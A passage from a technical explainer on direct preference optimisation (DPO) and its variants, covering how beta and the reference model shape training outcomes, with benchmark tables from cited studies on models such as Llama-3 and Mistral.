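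However, the multiplier reaches zero at u = 1, so the loss doesn't push the chosen response's probability beyond e times its probability under the reference model. SquaredPO also has to prevent a collapse like the one in the worked example, because it can't reverse one. The rejected response there has fallen even further than the chosen one, so the loss is practically zero.

In the main experiment, Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts, updating only a small set of add-on weights. GPT-4 compared the model's summaries from before and after this training.

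| Passes through the data | SquaredPO | Chi-squared variant | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8% | 51.2% | 51.8% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 48.9% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 51.0% | 48.3% | 34.7% |

SquaredPO avoided DPO's later decline, but it barely improved on the untrained model at any point. A developer who stops DPO after one pass gains little from switching. SquaredPO still made the chosen responses less likely, but the drop was smaller than with DPO. Of the chosen responses that became less likely in the first pass, 99.6% kept becoming less likely in every later pass with DPO, compared with 4.2% with SquaredPO. The researchers used standard DPO settings and didn't tune them for SquaredPO.

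### Treating close pairs differently

Two other methods keep DPO for most pairs and change what happens to pairs whose responses are close. Pang and colleagues do this with MixDPO, the combination of DPO and SFT described earlier. For each pair,

loss = DPO loss if the rating gap is at least τ, and otherwise −log π(chosen) / number of tokens

For the close pairs, b is zero, so training cannot make the chosen response less likely by making a similar rejected one less likely. But the model then imitates a response that the raters considered hardly better than the alternative, and it learns nothing from the comparison.

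The gain depends heavily on the threshold τ. At 0.5, which sends 7,387 pairs to SFT, Llama-3-8B reached the 14.4% length-controlled win rate reported earlier, against 9.4% for DPO. The win rate fell to 6.5% at 1.0 and to 3.8% at 1.5, where about half the data goes to SFT and the result is almost the same as before preference training. Pang and colleagues also swapped the closest tenth of the pairs with the next closest tenth to imitate errors in the ratings. The win rate fell to 8.7%, below DPO's, which suggests the method is hard to rely on when the ratings come from a noisy judge.

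*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, whose extended version dates from September 2026, avoids using a loss on close pairs altogether. Its method, ComPO, defines closeness by the reference model's log-probabilities instead of ratings, and treats a pair as close if they differ by at most 3. After ordinary DPO on the other pairs, each update works as follows:

1. Add about 1,600 to 1,800 small random changes, one at a time, to the weights of the output layer.
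2. For each change, check whether the chosen response becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely.
3. Add up the successful changes and subtract the others to get a direction, and drop its smallest entries.
4. Move the weights in that direction, or skip the update if too few changes succeeded.

ComPO counts a change that lowers the probability of both responses as a failure even if it widens the margin, whereas DPO's loss rewards such a change. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, ComPO raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from DPO's 32.6% to 35.8%, using only 100 close pairs. Leaving out the close pairs gave 32.9%, so most of the gain came from the new procedure. With Mistral-7B-Instruct, the same score rose from 24.1% to 26.2%, but the win rate on Arena-Hard fell from 14.4% to 10.5%. The paper suggests that shorter answers explain the fall. In a later comparison with GPT-4.1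 as the judge and more random changes per update, ComPO scored slightly above DPO on Arena-Hard, so the choice of judge may partly explain the earlier fall.

It is less clear that preventing displacement produced these gains. In one run on a single pair, the chosen log-probability rose from −46.76 to −46.73 and the rejected one fell from −47.41 to −47.52. Both changes are in the intended direction, but they are tiny compared with the drops of 48 and 59 in the refusal experiment. The method is also slow for so few pairs. At the reported speed of 600 random changes in 50 seconds, apparently on 30 GPUs, 100 updates for Mistral would take nearly four hours.

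An online version of ComPO also samples unlabelled responses from the current policy, and takes smaller steps when the policy has moved far from the reference model. On Qwen3-4B-Base, DPO had a length-controlled win rate of 15.3%, offline ComPO 16.2% and online ComPO 17.4%. Reusing pairs that had recently given successful updates raised the online version's win rate to 18.6%.

### Results in other authors' tests

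Most of the evidence for each of these losses comes from the paper that proposes it, on benchmarks its authors chose. Comparisons that include a method only as a baseline are a useful check, though they have their own bias because authors have less reason to tune a rival method.

Pang and colleagues tested DPOP on Llama-3-8B and UltraFeedback, where it had a length-controlled win rate of 4.5%, about the same as DPO+NLL's and less than half of DPO's. Without the correction for length, DPOP won 4.0% of comparisons, down from 10.2% before preference training. Poor chosen responses may be part of the reason. Each is only the best of four responses from a mixed pool of models, so keeping its probability from falling can mean imitating mediocre text. SFT on UltraFeedback's chosen responses alone cut the length-controlled win rate from 3.7% to 0.3%.

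Cho and colleagues got better results from the same two methods with Qwen2.5 models. They trained on UltraFeedback for IFEval, which tests whether models follow explicit instructions, and on a reasoning dataset for GSM8K.

| Method | IFEval, 0.5B model | IFEval, 7B model | GSM8K, 0.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.3 | 72.7 | 27.5 |
| DPO+NLL | 26.0 | 73.5 | 26.9 |
| DPOP | 26.5 | 72.5 | 29.0 |
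| BDPO | 27.2 | 74.3 | 30.0 |

Each figure comes from one training run. IFEval has 541 prompts, so the sampling error on a score near 70 is about two points, which is larger than any difference from DPO in the 7B column. DPOP helped the small model on both tests and made no clear difference to the larger one. These findings and DPOP's poor score on AlpacaEval 2 suggest that raising the chosen response's probability does not reliably improve what a model writes.

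The ACPO experiments included DPO-Shift with f set to 0.95. On POPE, the 14B model trained with DPO-Shift scored 89.00, nearly the same as with ACPO and above its score of 88.48 before preference training. The 8B model scored 86.87, almost the same as with DPO and about two points below its score before preference training.

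## How beta changes the result

Most of these modified losses keep beta, and a poor choice of beta can be enough to ruin a DPO run. The best value varies widely between settings. It was 0.001 in one published experiment and 5 in another.

### Two roles in the gradient

On a single pair, DPO raises the chosen response's log-probability and lowers the rejected one's with a strength of

push = β × σ(−β × relative margin)

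He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SP²DPO*, separate the two roles that beta plays in this expression. It scales the push where it appears in front, and inside the logistic function it determines how quickly the push fades as the margin grows. A larger beta pushes harder at first, but the push fades sooner.

| Relative margin | Push at β = 0.5 | Push at β = 0.1 | Push at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
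| 0 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 5 | 0.038 | 0.038 | 0.0049 |
| 20 | 0.00002 | 0.012 | 0.0045 |
| 100 | Almost 0 | 0.000005 | 0.0027 |

At a margin of 5, betas of 0.5 and 0.1 give equally large gradients, and above it 0.5 gives the smaller one. Above a margin of about 31, even a beta of 0.01 gives a larger gradient than 0.1.

For the implicit rewards to give a label a probability of 0.9, beta times the margin must reach log 9, or about 2.2. The margin must therefore reach about 4.4 at beta 0.5, 22 at beta 0.1 and 220 at beta 0.01. By that point the pair's weight in the gradient has fallen to a fifth of its starting value, and the pair soon has little effect on training.

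To reach these margins, the policy must increase the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one, relative to the reference model, by a factor of 81 at beta 0.5, 3.5 billion at beta 0.1 and about 10⁹⁵ at beta 0.01. The last factor is less extreme than it looks, because in a long response it is the product of many small changes in token probabilities. If both responses have 300 tokens and contribute equally to the margin, each token's probability changes by a factor of 1.44 on average.

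### Why papers contradict each other

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) write in *β-DPO* that lower beta values produce aggressive updates and higher values produce conservative ones. He and colleagues describe the reverse, with larger values enforcing stronger updates and smaller values keeping the policy closer to the reference model. Fu and Xue (2026) likewise warn in *TPMM-DPO* that a large beta may let the policy move too far from the reference model.

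Both descriptions can be correct, but at different points in training. With plain gradient descent, a run at beta 0.5 takes first steps five times as large as a run at beta 0.1, so if both stop after a few steps, the run at 0.5 has moved further. Given enough steps, the run at 0.1 moves further, because its preference pairs keep changing the model long after those in the 0.5 run have stopped.

Developers usually train language models with Adam, though, rather than plain gradient descent. Adam divides each parameter's update by a running average of the size of its recent gradients, so multiplying every gradient by five leaves the updates almost unchanged unless the gradients are so small that the constant epsilon dominates the divisor. This removes most of the effect of the beta that multiplies the gradient. The beta inside the logistic function still matters because it changes how much each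 pair counts relative to the others, although Adam partly compensates when all the gradients shrink together. With Adam and a fixed learning rate, a smaller beta therefore normally lets the policy move further, as Wu and colleagues describe.

*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) writes the coefficient of the KL penalty as 1/β rather than the usual β, so a larger beta in that paper means a weaker penalty.

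### What beta restrains

In RLHF, beta scales a penalty for drift from the reference model, measured on the policy's own samples, whereas in DPO it acts only on the responses in the preference pairs. In *Generalized Preference Optimization*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) show that this offline regularisation generally differs from the KL penalty it is meant to replace.

The difference is visible when beta times the margin is small. The DPO loss on a pair is then approximately

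log 2 − (β/2) × margin + (β²/8) × margin²

The middle term rewards a larger margin, and the last term penalises the square of that margin. This penalty is the only restraint in the expression, and it depends on the gap between the two listed responses.

This restraint doesn't last, because the approximation has its minimum at a margin of 2/β, while the true loss keeps falling as the margin grows. If a pair always has the same label, beta makes the push towards a larger margin fade but never reverses it. The loss pushes the policy back only when a pair has conflicting labels. For example, if 90% of labellers prefer one response and the dataset records all their votes, the loss has its minimum at a margin of 2.2/β, and the dissenting votes push the policy back if the margin grows beyond that.

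### Unanimous preferences and IPO

Azar and colleagues built an objection to DPO on this point in 2023 and proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO) in response. They start from a more general objective, which *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) sets out:

(average of Ψ(p)) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here p is the probability that labellers prefer the policy's response to one drawn from some fixed source, and Ψ is any non-decreasing function of p. Under the optimal policy, each response's probability is its reference probability times exp(average Ψ / β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

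DPO corresponds to Ψ(p) = log(p / (1 − p)), which recovers the Bradley-Terry reward difference. This function is 2.2 at p = 0.9, 6.9 at p = 0.999, and infinite at p = 1, when everyone prefers A to B. Dividing an infinite reward difference by beta leaves it infinite, so the optimal policy never generates B, whether beta is 0.1 or 100.

Most datasets contain one label per pair, so preferences usually appear unanimous even where labellers would have split 60 to 40. Nath, Jung and colleagues (2024) found in *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* that the two responses had equal scores in about 17% of UltraFeedback pairs. DPO treats those labels as unanimous too.

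RLHF trains its reward model on the same labels, but *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) reports Azar and colleagues' view that learning a separate reward function is an important source of regularisation. A reward model that doesn't fit the labels perfectly gives finite scores, so the KL penalty can keep the policy close to the reference model.

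IPO replaces Ψ with the identity, Ψ(p) = p, which can't exceed 1. In the form given by *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), the loss on a pair is

( β × relative margin − ½ )²

The ½ in the target margin, 1/(2β), comes from the same example. If the comparison response is equally likely to be A or B, and a response ties with itself, A wins 75% of the time and B 25%, a difference of one half. The loss is lowest at the target margin, which is 5 at beta 0.1, and training reduces any larger margin. If the reference model gives A and B equal probability, the optimal policy generates A 99.3% of the time at beta 0.1 and 62% at beta 1.

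The argument concerns the optimum, which real DPO runs don't reach. They usually make one to three passes over the data, and at beta 0.1 the gradient weight on a pair has fallen by more than 99.9% by the time its margin reaches 100. Beta therefore has a large effect on the result of a finite run, even though it would have none on the result of an infinite one.

IPO also fixes only part of the problem. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO's loss controls the ratio between two responses but leaves the policy free to move away from the reference model in other ways. For instance, both policies in the earlier three-response example have an IPO loss of practically zero when beta is 0.23.

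In tests by Tang and colleagues, DPO, IPO and several related losses achieved similar trade-offs between performance and regularisation once each had its own best beta. The best values differed considerably because some losses restrain the policy more than others at the same beta, so a value that works for DPO may not work for IPO.

### A sweep on two models from 2023

The best-known sweep of beta is in Liu, Liu and Cohan's *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024). They trained SFT versions of Mistral-7B and Llama 2 7B (Tulu-2-7B) on UltraFeedback for three passes and kept the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out pairs. Zephyr and Tulu 2, two well-known models from 2023, had used a beta of 0.1 with much the same recipe.

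The scores below are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The other columns give the share of held-out pairs ranked correctly, either by the implicit reward or by the policy's own log-probabilities. "Untrained" is the SFT model, whose implicit rewards are all zero.

| Beta | Mistral score | Tulu score | Mistral, implicit reward | Mistral, policy | Tulu, implicit reward | Tulu, policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
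| Untrained | 7.57 | 8.50 | 50.0% | 43.5% | 50.0% | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 9.38 | 71.8% | 49.5% | 77.3% | 46.2% |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 9.96 | 74.4% | 51.3% | 77.8% | 48.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 10.46 | 74.6% | 54.4% | 76.6% | 53.6% |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 7.86 | 75.1% | 60.5% | 75.8% | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | Degenerate | 76.6% | 70.4% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

Both models scored highest with a beta well below 0.1, and their scores fell quickly when beta was lowered further. With about 800 instructions, the sampling error on a score near 14 is roughly one point, so the difference between Mistral's scores at 0.02 and 0.01 is not meaningful, but the drop at 0.005 is probably real. In a repeat with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model, the score also peaked at 0.02, at 5.89 compared with 4.82 before DPO. It fell to 4.91 at 0.01 but rose to 5.52 at 0.005, which suggests noise. At 0.001 the model degenerated.

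The ranking columns show the effect of the fading push. The implicit reward's accuracy hardly depends on beta, because it needs only a positive margin. For the policy itself to rank a pair correctly, it must also overcome the reference model's preference. If the reference model gives the rejected response a log-probability 40 higher than the chosen one, the policy ranks the chosen response first only once the margin exceeds 40. At that margin, the push has fallen to about 4% of its initial strength with a beta of 0.1, but only to 80% with a beta of 0.01.

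Ranking accuracy is still a bad criterion for choosing beta. The policies ranked responses most accurately at a beta of 0.005, but at that value Mistral's answers scored lower than at 0.1 and Tulu produced no usable answers.

Liu and colleagues looked for the cause in individual tokens. As beta fell, the probabilities of a small set of tokens changed by extreme amounts, and some tokens became about 22,000 (e¹⁰) times less likely on average. Among common tokens, the end-of-response token lost the most probability. Mistral's answers at beta 0.01 were 75% longer than before DPO. The DPO loss uses only the sum of the log-probability changes over a response's tokens, so a large change to one token can have the same effect on the loss as small changes to many.

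### Over-optimisation

Tang and colleagues varied beta and the length of training, and found that performance first rose and then fell, for DPO and for other losses. The same had happened in the earlier experiments with Reddit summaries.

The clearest example of what goes wrong is in *Direct Preference Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2023), where Yang, Chen and colleagues trained BLOOMZ-mt, a model with 7.1 billion parameters, on its own translations from Chinese to English. They sampled eight translations of each sentence and ranked them with BLEURT, a learned measure of translation quality. They then scored the trained models with BLEURT and two measures they had not used for the ranking: COMET, which is also learned, and BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with a human translation.

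| Beta | BLEURT | COMET | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 60.3 | 77.0 | 16.4 |
| 0.9 | 61.8 | 77.9 | 17.6 |
| 0.7 | 63.3 | 77.7 | 16.4 |
| 0.5 | 64.0 | 76.1 | 14.3 |
| 0.3 | 64.8 | 73.5 | 11.8 |
| 0.1 | 64.5 | 71.3 | 9.9 |

At beta 0.9, all three measures improved. Lower values raised BLEURT further but reduced the other two measures, which were far below their starting values at 0.1. The translations had become repetitive, and BLEURT did not penalise this. Someone tuning beta on BLEURT alone would have chosen 0.3, one of the worst settings.

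### Noisy labels

In *Learning from Saturated Data* (June 2026), Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev reached the opposite conclusion from Liu and colleagues about whether to raise or lower beta from 0.1. They asked whether Qwen3-1.7B-Base could learn from sums it already solved every time. Both responses in each pair were correct, and the model itself judged which was better. On these sums, its judgements had a rank correlation of only 0.15 with those of a much stronger model. The test used 200 longer sums, with eight attempts at each.

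| Training | Accuracy | Solved at least once in eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.63% | 51.5% |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 5.06% | 26.0% |
| DPO, β = 0.3 | 6.50% | 31.0% |
| DPO, β = 0.5 | 8.75% | 38.0% |
| DPO, β = 2 | 12.81% | 52.0% |
| DPO, β = 5 | 13.56% | 53.0% |
| SFT | 14.62% | 51.0% |

The usual beta of 0.1 halved the model's accuracy. A beta of 5 raised accuracy slightly, but SFT on correct answers raised it more. Hiss and colleagues attribute the need for such a large beta to the noisy labels. With labels this poor, a large beta probably helps mainly by stopping the policy before it learns much from them.

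All the DPO runs in the table used four passes over the data and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶. A single pass or a lower learning rate would also have kept the policy closer to where it started, so the experiment doesn't show that a beta of 0.1 is too small for noisy data in general.

A larger beta concentrates training on the pairs that disagree with what the policy has learned. These include the hardest pairs and the mislabelled ones, so a large beta protects against wrong labels only in some ways. Suppose the policy has learned to give correctly labelled pairs a margin of 20, so a mislabelled pair has a margin of −20. The mislabelled pair gets about seven times the gradient weight of a correct one at beta 0.1, but only 1.2 times at beta 0.01.

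Repeating DPO can further weaken beta's limit on how far the policy moves from the original reference model. Fu and Xue ran three rounds of iterative DPO on a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters, flipping 10% of the labels and using each round's policy as the next reference model. Performance peaked in the second round and declined in the third. Beta was 0.1 throughout, but by the earlier calculation for repeated rounds, three complete rounds are equivalent to one round with a beta of 0.033.

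### Learning rate and stability

The learning rate and beta both affect how far a policy moves, so the results of sweeping one depend on the value of the other. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) varied both in *Harnessing Negative Signals*, a study of mathematical reasoning. They took a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model, already fine-tuned on correct solutions, and ran DPO for one pass over 53,000 pairs of correct and incorrect solutions generated by a stronger model.

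The first comparison used beta values of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, with learning rates of 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁸, respectively. Accuracy on Math500 peaked at about 80.9%, 80.3% and 78.3%, in the same order. The run with the smallest beta then collapsed, and the log-probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected solutions dropped sharply. The other two runs remained stable.

Xu and colleagues chose these learning rates to make the initial steps similar in size, and report that they were. Plain gradient descent would give that result, but they used AdamW, a variant of Adam, which should make the step size depend mostly on the learning rate. The steps could still have been similar if the gradients were so small that epsilon, the constant added to AdamW's denominator, dominated. Otherwise, the run at beta 0.001 was training a hundred times faster than the run at 0.1.

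A second comparison avoids the problem by trying several learning rates for each beta. The best peak was 82.3% at beta 0.001 and 81.2% at 0.01, both with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷. The shared best rate fits the idea that Adam cancels most of the scaling. Xu and colleagues conclude that a larger beta improves stability but lowers peak accuracy. The direction of the effect is plausible, but the gap of about one point is small for peaks picked from a noisy curve. In a later evaluation with more samples per problem, their best DPO run at beta 0.001 scored 81.3%.

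As beta approaches zero, every pair gets equal weight in the gradient, however large its margin. Xu and colleagues tested a loss of this kind, without a reference model and with each response's log-probability averaged over its tokens. It scored 81.7%, as good as tuned DPO, but training collapsed at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. Multiplying the gradient term for the incorrect solution by 0.8 prevented the collapse at that rate.

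Training length matters for the same reason. In a short run with a low learning rate, margins may never reach 5, in which case the gradient weight on each pair at beta 0.1 stays at least three-quarters of its initial value. Under Adam, a beta of 0.01 would then give almost identical results. The results differ only once margins become large, so a beta that looked safe in a brief trial may fail in a longer run.

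### Averaging over length

Some losses divide each log-probability by the number of tokens in the response. One is simple preference optimisation (SimPO), which also drops the reference model:

loss = −log σ( β × [average log π(chosen) − average log π(rejected)] − γ )

Each average is over the tokens of one response, and γ is the margin by which the chosen response has to outscore the rejected one. Xu and colleagues ran SimPO with betas of 2 and 10, which would be very large for DPO.

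SimPO's beta values are on a different scale from DPO's because they multiply the average log-probability per token rather than the total. A beta of 2 on the average has the same effect as 0.01 on the total for a 200-token response, or 0.001 for a 2,000-token response. When the two responses in a pair differ in length, no single DPO beta is equivalent, because averaging gives each token in the shorter response more weight. A reported beta is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the code summed or averaged the log-probabilities. The trade-off remained in the SimPO runs, where training with beta 10 collapsed later than with beta 2 but had a slightly lower peak.

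Response length may also explain some of the disagreement between studies of ordinary DPO, which sums log-probabilities over tokens. A given margin requires a larger change per token in a short response than in a long one. The translation study, which used single sentences, needed a beta of 0.7 or more. Liu and colleagues got their best results at 0.01 to 0.02 with ordinary chat answers, and Xu and colleagues at 0.001 with long chains of reasoning. These values fall as responses get longer, as expected, but the studies also differ in their models, labels and learning rates.

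### A separate beta for each pair

If the best beta depends on the data, one value may not suit every pair in a mixed dataset. Wu and colleagues tested this with Pythia models and Anthropic's dialogue data. They call the original pairs low-gap because the two responses are of similar quality. They made high-gap pairs by replacing the rejected response with one from a small SFT model. Raising beta from 0.1 to 0.5 cut the win rate from 42% to 33% on low-gap pairs, but a larger beta helped on high-gap pairs.

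In the high-gap pairs, as in the GPT-4o safety pairs described earlier, the source of a response perfectly predicts its label. A small beta may have let the model keep learning stylistic differences after it had learned everything useful.

The method they propose, β-DPO, first considers a beta for each pair:

β_i = β₀ × [ 1 + α × (M_i − M₀) ]

M_i is the pair's implicit reward difference at the base value β₀, M₀ is a running average of these differences, and α is between 0 and 1. Pairs that the policy already separates widely get a larger beta, so their effect on training fades even faster. Wu and colleagues found this per-pair adjustment unstable. One possible reason is that the formula can make beta negative. With β₀ at 0.1, α at 0.5 and M₀ at 1, a pair with a relative margin of −20 gets a beta of −0.05. Unless the code sets a lower limit on beta, training on that pair then pushes the policy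 further towards the rejected response.

They therefore set one beta for each batch from the average of its M_i, and favour pairs whose M_i is close to the overall average. They report improvements of more than 10% on Pythia models with 0.41 to 2.8 billion parameters.

SP²DPO fixes each preference pair's beta before training. Three language models score how large the difference between the two responses is and how confident they are that the label is right. The product of the two scores determines beta, which ranges from 0.03 to 0.3.

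This method also gives a larger beta to pairs with a larger gap, but He and colleagues want those pairs to count for more, whereas Wu and colleagues want them to count for less. Adam can't cancel the differences in beta between pairs, because it rescales the combined gradient of the whole batch. A pair with a beta of 0.3 therefore starts with a gradient ten times as large as that of a pair with a beta of 0.03, but beyond a margin of about 10 its gradient is smaller. He and colleagues prove that multiplying each pair's loss by a fixed weight would not have this effect, since a weight can't change how quickly the gradient shrinks as the margin grows.

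He and colleagues trained four instruction-tuned models on 59,960 UltraFeedback pairs and measured length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma-3-4B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.81 | 38.96 | 13.68 | 30.65 |
| DPO, random beta for each pair | 6.02 | 39.35 | – | 32.02 |
| DPO, best single beta | 7.45 | 41.08 | 32.57 | 34.80 |
| SP²DPO, all judges combined | 6.82 | 41.02 | – | 34.19 |
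| SP²DPO, best version | 7.55 | 42.15 | 31.23 | 34.19 |

The combined version beat random betas on all three models tested, so the judgements contain useful information, but it did not beat a single well-chosen beta on any of them. The best version beat a single well-chosen beta on two of four models, but He and colleagues selected it from many combinations of judge and prompt by its score on the same benchmark. They tried only 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 as single betas, not the much smaller values that worked best for Liu and colleagues on the same dataset.

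## How the reference model changes the result

Beta multiplies the relative margin, which compares the policy with the reference model. The policy margin is the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, both under the policy. The relative margin is the policy margin minus the reference margin, so the DPO loss on a pair is

loss = −log σ( β × [policy margin − reference margin] )

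The reference model enters only through the reference margin, a single number for each pair. This number is the starting line from which DPO measures the policy's progress, so it also affects the pair's weight in the gradient:

w = σ( β × [reference margin − policy margin] )

When training starts from the reference model, the policy and reference margins are equal and every pair has a weight of one half. As training continues, the weight depends on how far the policy's margin has moved from the reference margin. Suppose beta is 0.1 and the policy now gives both responses in a pair the same probability, so its margin is zero. If the reference margin is −20, the policy's margin has risen by 20 and the weight is 0.12. If the reference margin is +20, the policy's margin has fallen by 20 and the weight is 0.88. The policy's margin is the same in both cases, but DPO weights the pair more than seven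 times as heavily in the second.

### The standard choice

The reference is usually a frozen copy of the SFT model, but Rafailov and colleagues did not have the model that had written the responses in some of their datasets. For those datasets, they ran SFT on the chosen responses and used the result as the reference, which brought the reference closer to the missing model. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues did the same with Pythia models for dialogue and summarisation in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (2024).

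This substitute makes the chosen responses more likely, but it doesn't teach the reference model to rank them above the rejected ones. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned several pretrained models on chosen responses and measured their ranking accuracy, which is how often a model gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. Ranking accuracy hardly improved, which is unsurprising because this training never uses the rejected responses.

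### Pessimistic pairs

A pair is pessimistic if the reference model gives the rejected response the higher probability. In *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue that DPO stops learning from such pairs too early, which they call premature satisfaction. In their example, beta is 1, the reference margin is −3 and the policy margin has risen to −1. The relative margin is therefore 2, and the pair's weight has dropped from 0.5 to 0.12, although the policy still gives the rejected response 2.7 times the probability of the chosen one.

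Most developers use a beta much smaller than 1, and at those values the effect nearly disappears when margins are this small. At beta 0.1, the weight in the example would be 0.45. But real reference margins are often much larger than 3 in magnitude. In the previous section's example, with a margin of −40, little of the push was left at beta 0.1 by the time the policy ranked the pair correctly.

Chen and colleagues found that DPO rarely reverses the reference model's ranking, and that the reference model's log-probabilities largely determined which pairs the trained model ranked correctly. They measured four public models from 2023 and early 2024 on AlpacaFarm's validation set of human preferences. Zephyr and Tulu 2 were trained with DPO, and the other two were the official chat versions of Llama 2 and Gemma. The last column gives the median accuracy, over a range of betas, that a perfect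 optimum of the DPO or RLHF objective would reach.

| Model | Ranking accuracy | Accuracy per token | Accuracy at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 42% | 54% | 99% |
| Tulu 2 7B | 42% | 53% | 99% |
| Gemma 7B | 40% | 54% | 93% |
| Llama 2 7B | 40% | 53% | 99% |

They calculate the optimum from the share p of raters who prefer the chosen response:

optimal odds of chosen to rejected = reference odds × [p / (1 − p)]^(1/β)

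If three quarters of raters prefer the chosen response and beta is 0.1, the second factor is 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, which is enough to overcome any reference margin above −11. With a 60% majority, the optimum corrects only margins above −4. The formula gives infinite odds when p is 1, so it treats any pair on which the sampled raters all happened to agree as certain. The accuracies in the last column may therefore be too high.

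Length accounts for part of the low ranking accuracy. Chosen responses are usually longer, which lowers their total log-probability. Suppose the chosen response has 300 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.70, and the rejected one has 250 tokens with an average of −0.76. The totals are −210 and −190, so the pair is pessimistic with a margin of −20, even though the chosen response has the higher average. Comparing averages per token instead of totals raised all four models' accuracy by 11 to 14 points.

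It is also unclear how much a wrong ranking matters to users. A model generating text doesn't choose between the two listed responses and would almost never write either of them word for word, although Yuan and colleagues describe the ranking as mirroring text generation. Chen and colleagues don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. They found that it rose with the win rate early in training, while the policy was close to the reference model, but that the two moved in opposite directions once the policy was too far from that model.

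### Hybrid-DPO

Yuan and colleagues propose Hybrid-DPO, which changes one line of the training code. It replaces a negative reference margin with zero:

loss = −log σ( β × [policy margin − max(0, reference margin)] )

Pairs that aren't pessimistic keep the ordinary DPO loss. In the example with a policy margin of −1, the weight becomes σ(1), or 0.73, so training still pushes the margin up strongly.

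The change also moves the optimum. If the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, the loss is lowest when the policy margin equals max(0, reference margin) plus the reward difference divided by beta. This margin always favours the better response, so an optimal policy ranks every pair correctly. However, the method no longer pulls the policy towards the reference model on pessimistic pairs. That is a disadvantage when the label is wrong and the reference model is right, and the paper acknowledges that the method may then amplify noise.

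In the cleanest test, Yuan and colleagues varied only the reference model. They started from the same SFT version of Llama-3-8B, trained for one pass on UltraFeedback with beta at 0.01, and measured win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Training | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 24.3% | 21.9% | 55.9% |
| DPO with an SFT term | 26.1% | 21.9% | 56.3% |
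| Hybrid-DPO | 28.8% | 28.5% | 60.4% |

In a direct comparison, the judge preferred Hybrid-DPO's answers to DPO's 56% of the time. Both runs took about seven hours.

The gain is larger than the explanation suggests, because premature satisfaction is mild at a beta of 0.01. A pair with a reference margin of −50 still has a weight of 0.38 under DPO when the policy first ranks the responses equally. Clipping the margin raises that pair's weight at the start of training only modestly, from 0.50 to 0.62. The benefit may come partly from how Hybrid-DPO distributes weight between pairs throughout training, rather than from renewed training on pairs that DPO had stopped learning from.

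The paper's headline figure, an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO, comes from combining clipping with two other changes. The reference model is a stronger one, already trained with SimPO, and the policy must exceed the clipped margin by 10. With all three changes, Llama-3-8B scored 34.7%, which is 10.4 points above DPO. Clipping alone gained 4.5 points. Removing only the extra margin lowered the score to 33.2%, and removing only the stronger reference lowered it to 29.3%.

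A stronger reference model doesn't make clipping redundant. Yuan and colleagues measured reference margins on the UltraFeedback training set for the pretrained Llama-3-8B, its SFT version and the version trained with SimPO. The stronger models had fewer pessimistic pairs, but about 45% of pairs were pessimistic even with the strongest.

### Are DPO and RLHF only conditionally equivalent?

Pessimistic pairs are also behind the claim in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, mentioned after the derivation of the loss. More exactly, Yang and colleagues argue that the two methods optimise the same objective if and only if every pair satisfies

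reference margin > −(reward difference) / β

When a pair violates this condition, they argue, DPO optimises only the policy's advantage over the reference model.

The substitution in the derivation does not need this condition, a point conceded in the paper's appendix. The dispute is therefore about where the DPO loss has its minimum.

Take the earlier example with a reference margin of −5, a reward difference of 0.3 and beta at 0.1, which violates the condition. Under the Bradley-Terry model, 57% of labellers prefer the better response. If the dataset contains all their votes, the average loss is

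−0.57 × log σ(β × relative margin) − 0.43 × log σ(−β × relative margin)

The DPO loss is lowest when σ(β × relative margin) equals 0.57, which gives a relative margin of 3 and a policy margin of −2. This matches the RLHF optimum calculated earlier, so both methods rank the pair wrongly. The formula that Chen and colleagues derive for the optimal odds also applies to both methods, whichever response the policy favours.

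The paper's proof that the condition is necessary takes the optimal RLHF policy, slightly increases its margin on a pair that violates the condition, and shows that the DPO loss falls. But the calculation includes only labels that favour the chosen response. With such labels, a larger margin always lowers the loss, so the same steps would work for a pair that satisfies the condition. The proof instead demonstrates the problem with unanimous labels that motivated IPO, which affects pairs whether or not they satisfy the condition.

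In practice, however, datasets usually have one label per pair and training stops early, so DPO can end with a low loss while the policy still ranks many pairs wrongly. These errors are visible in the logged policy margin but not in the loss curve.

#### How often the condition fails

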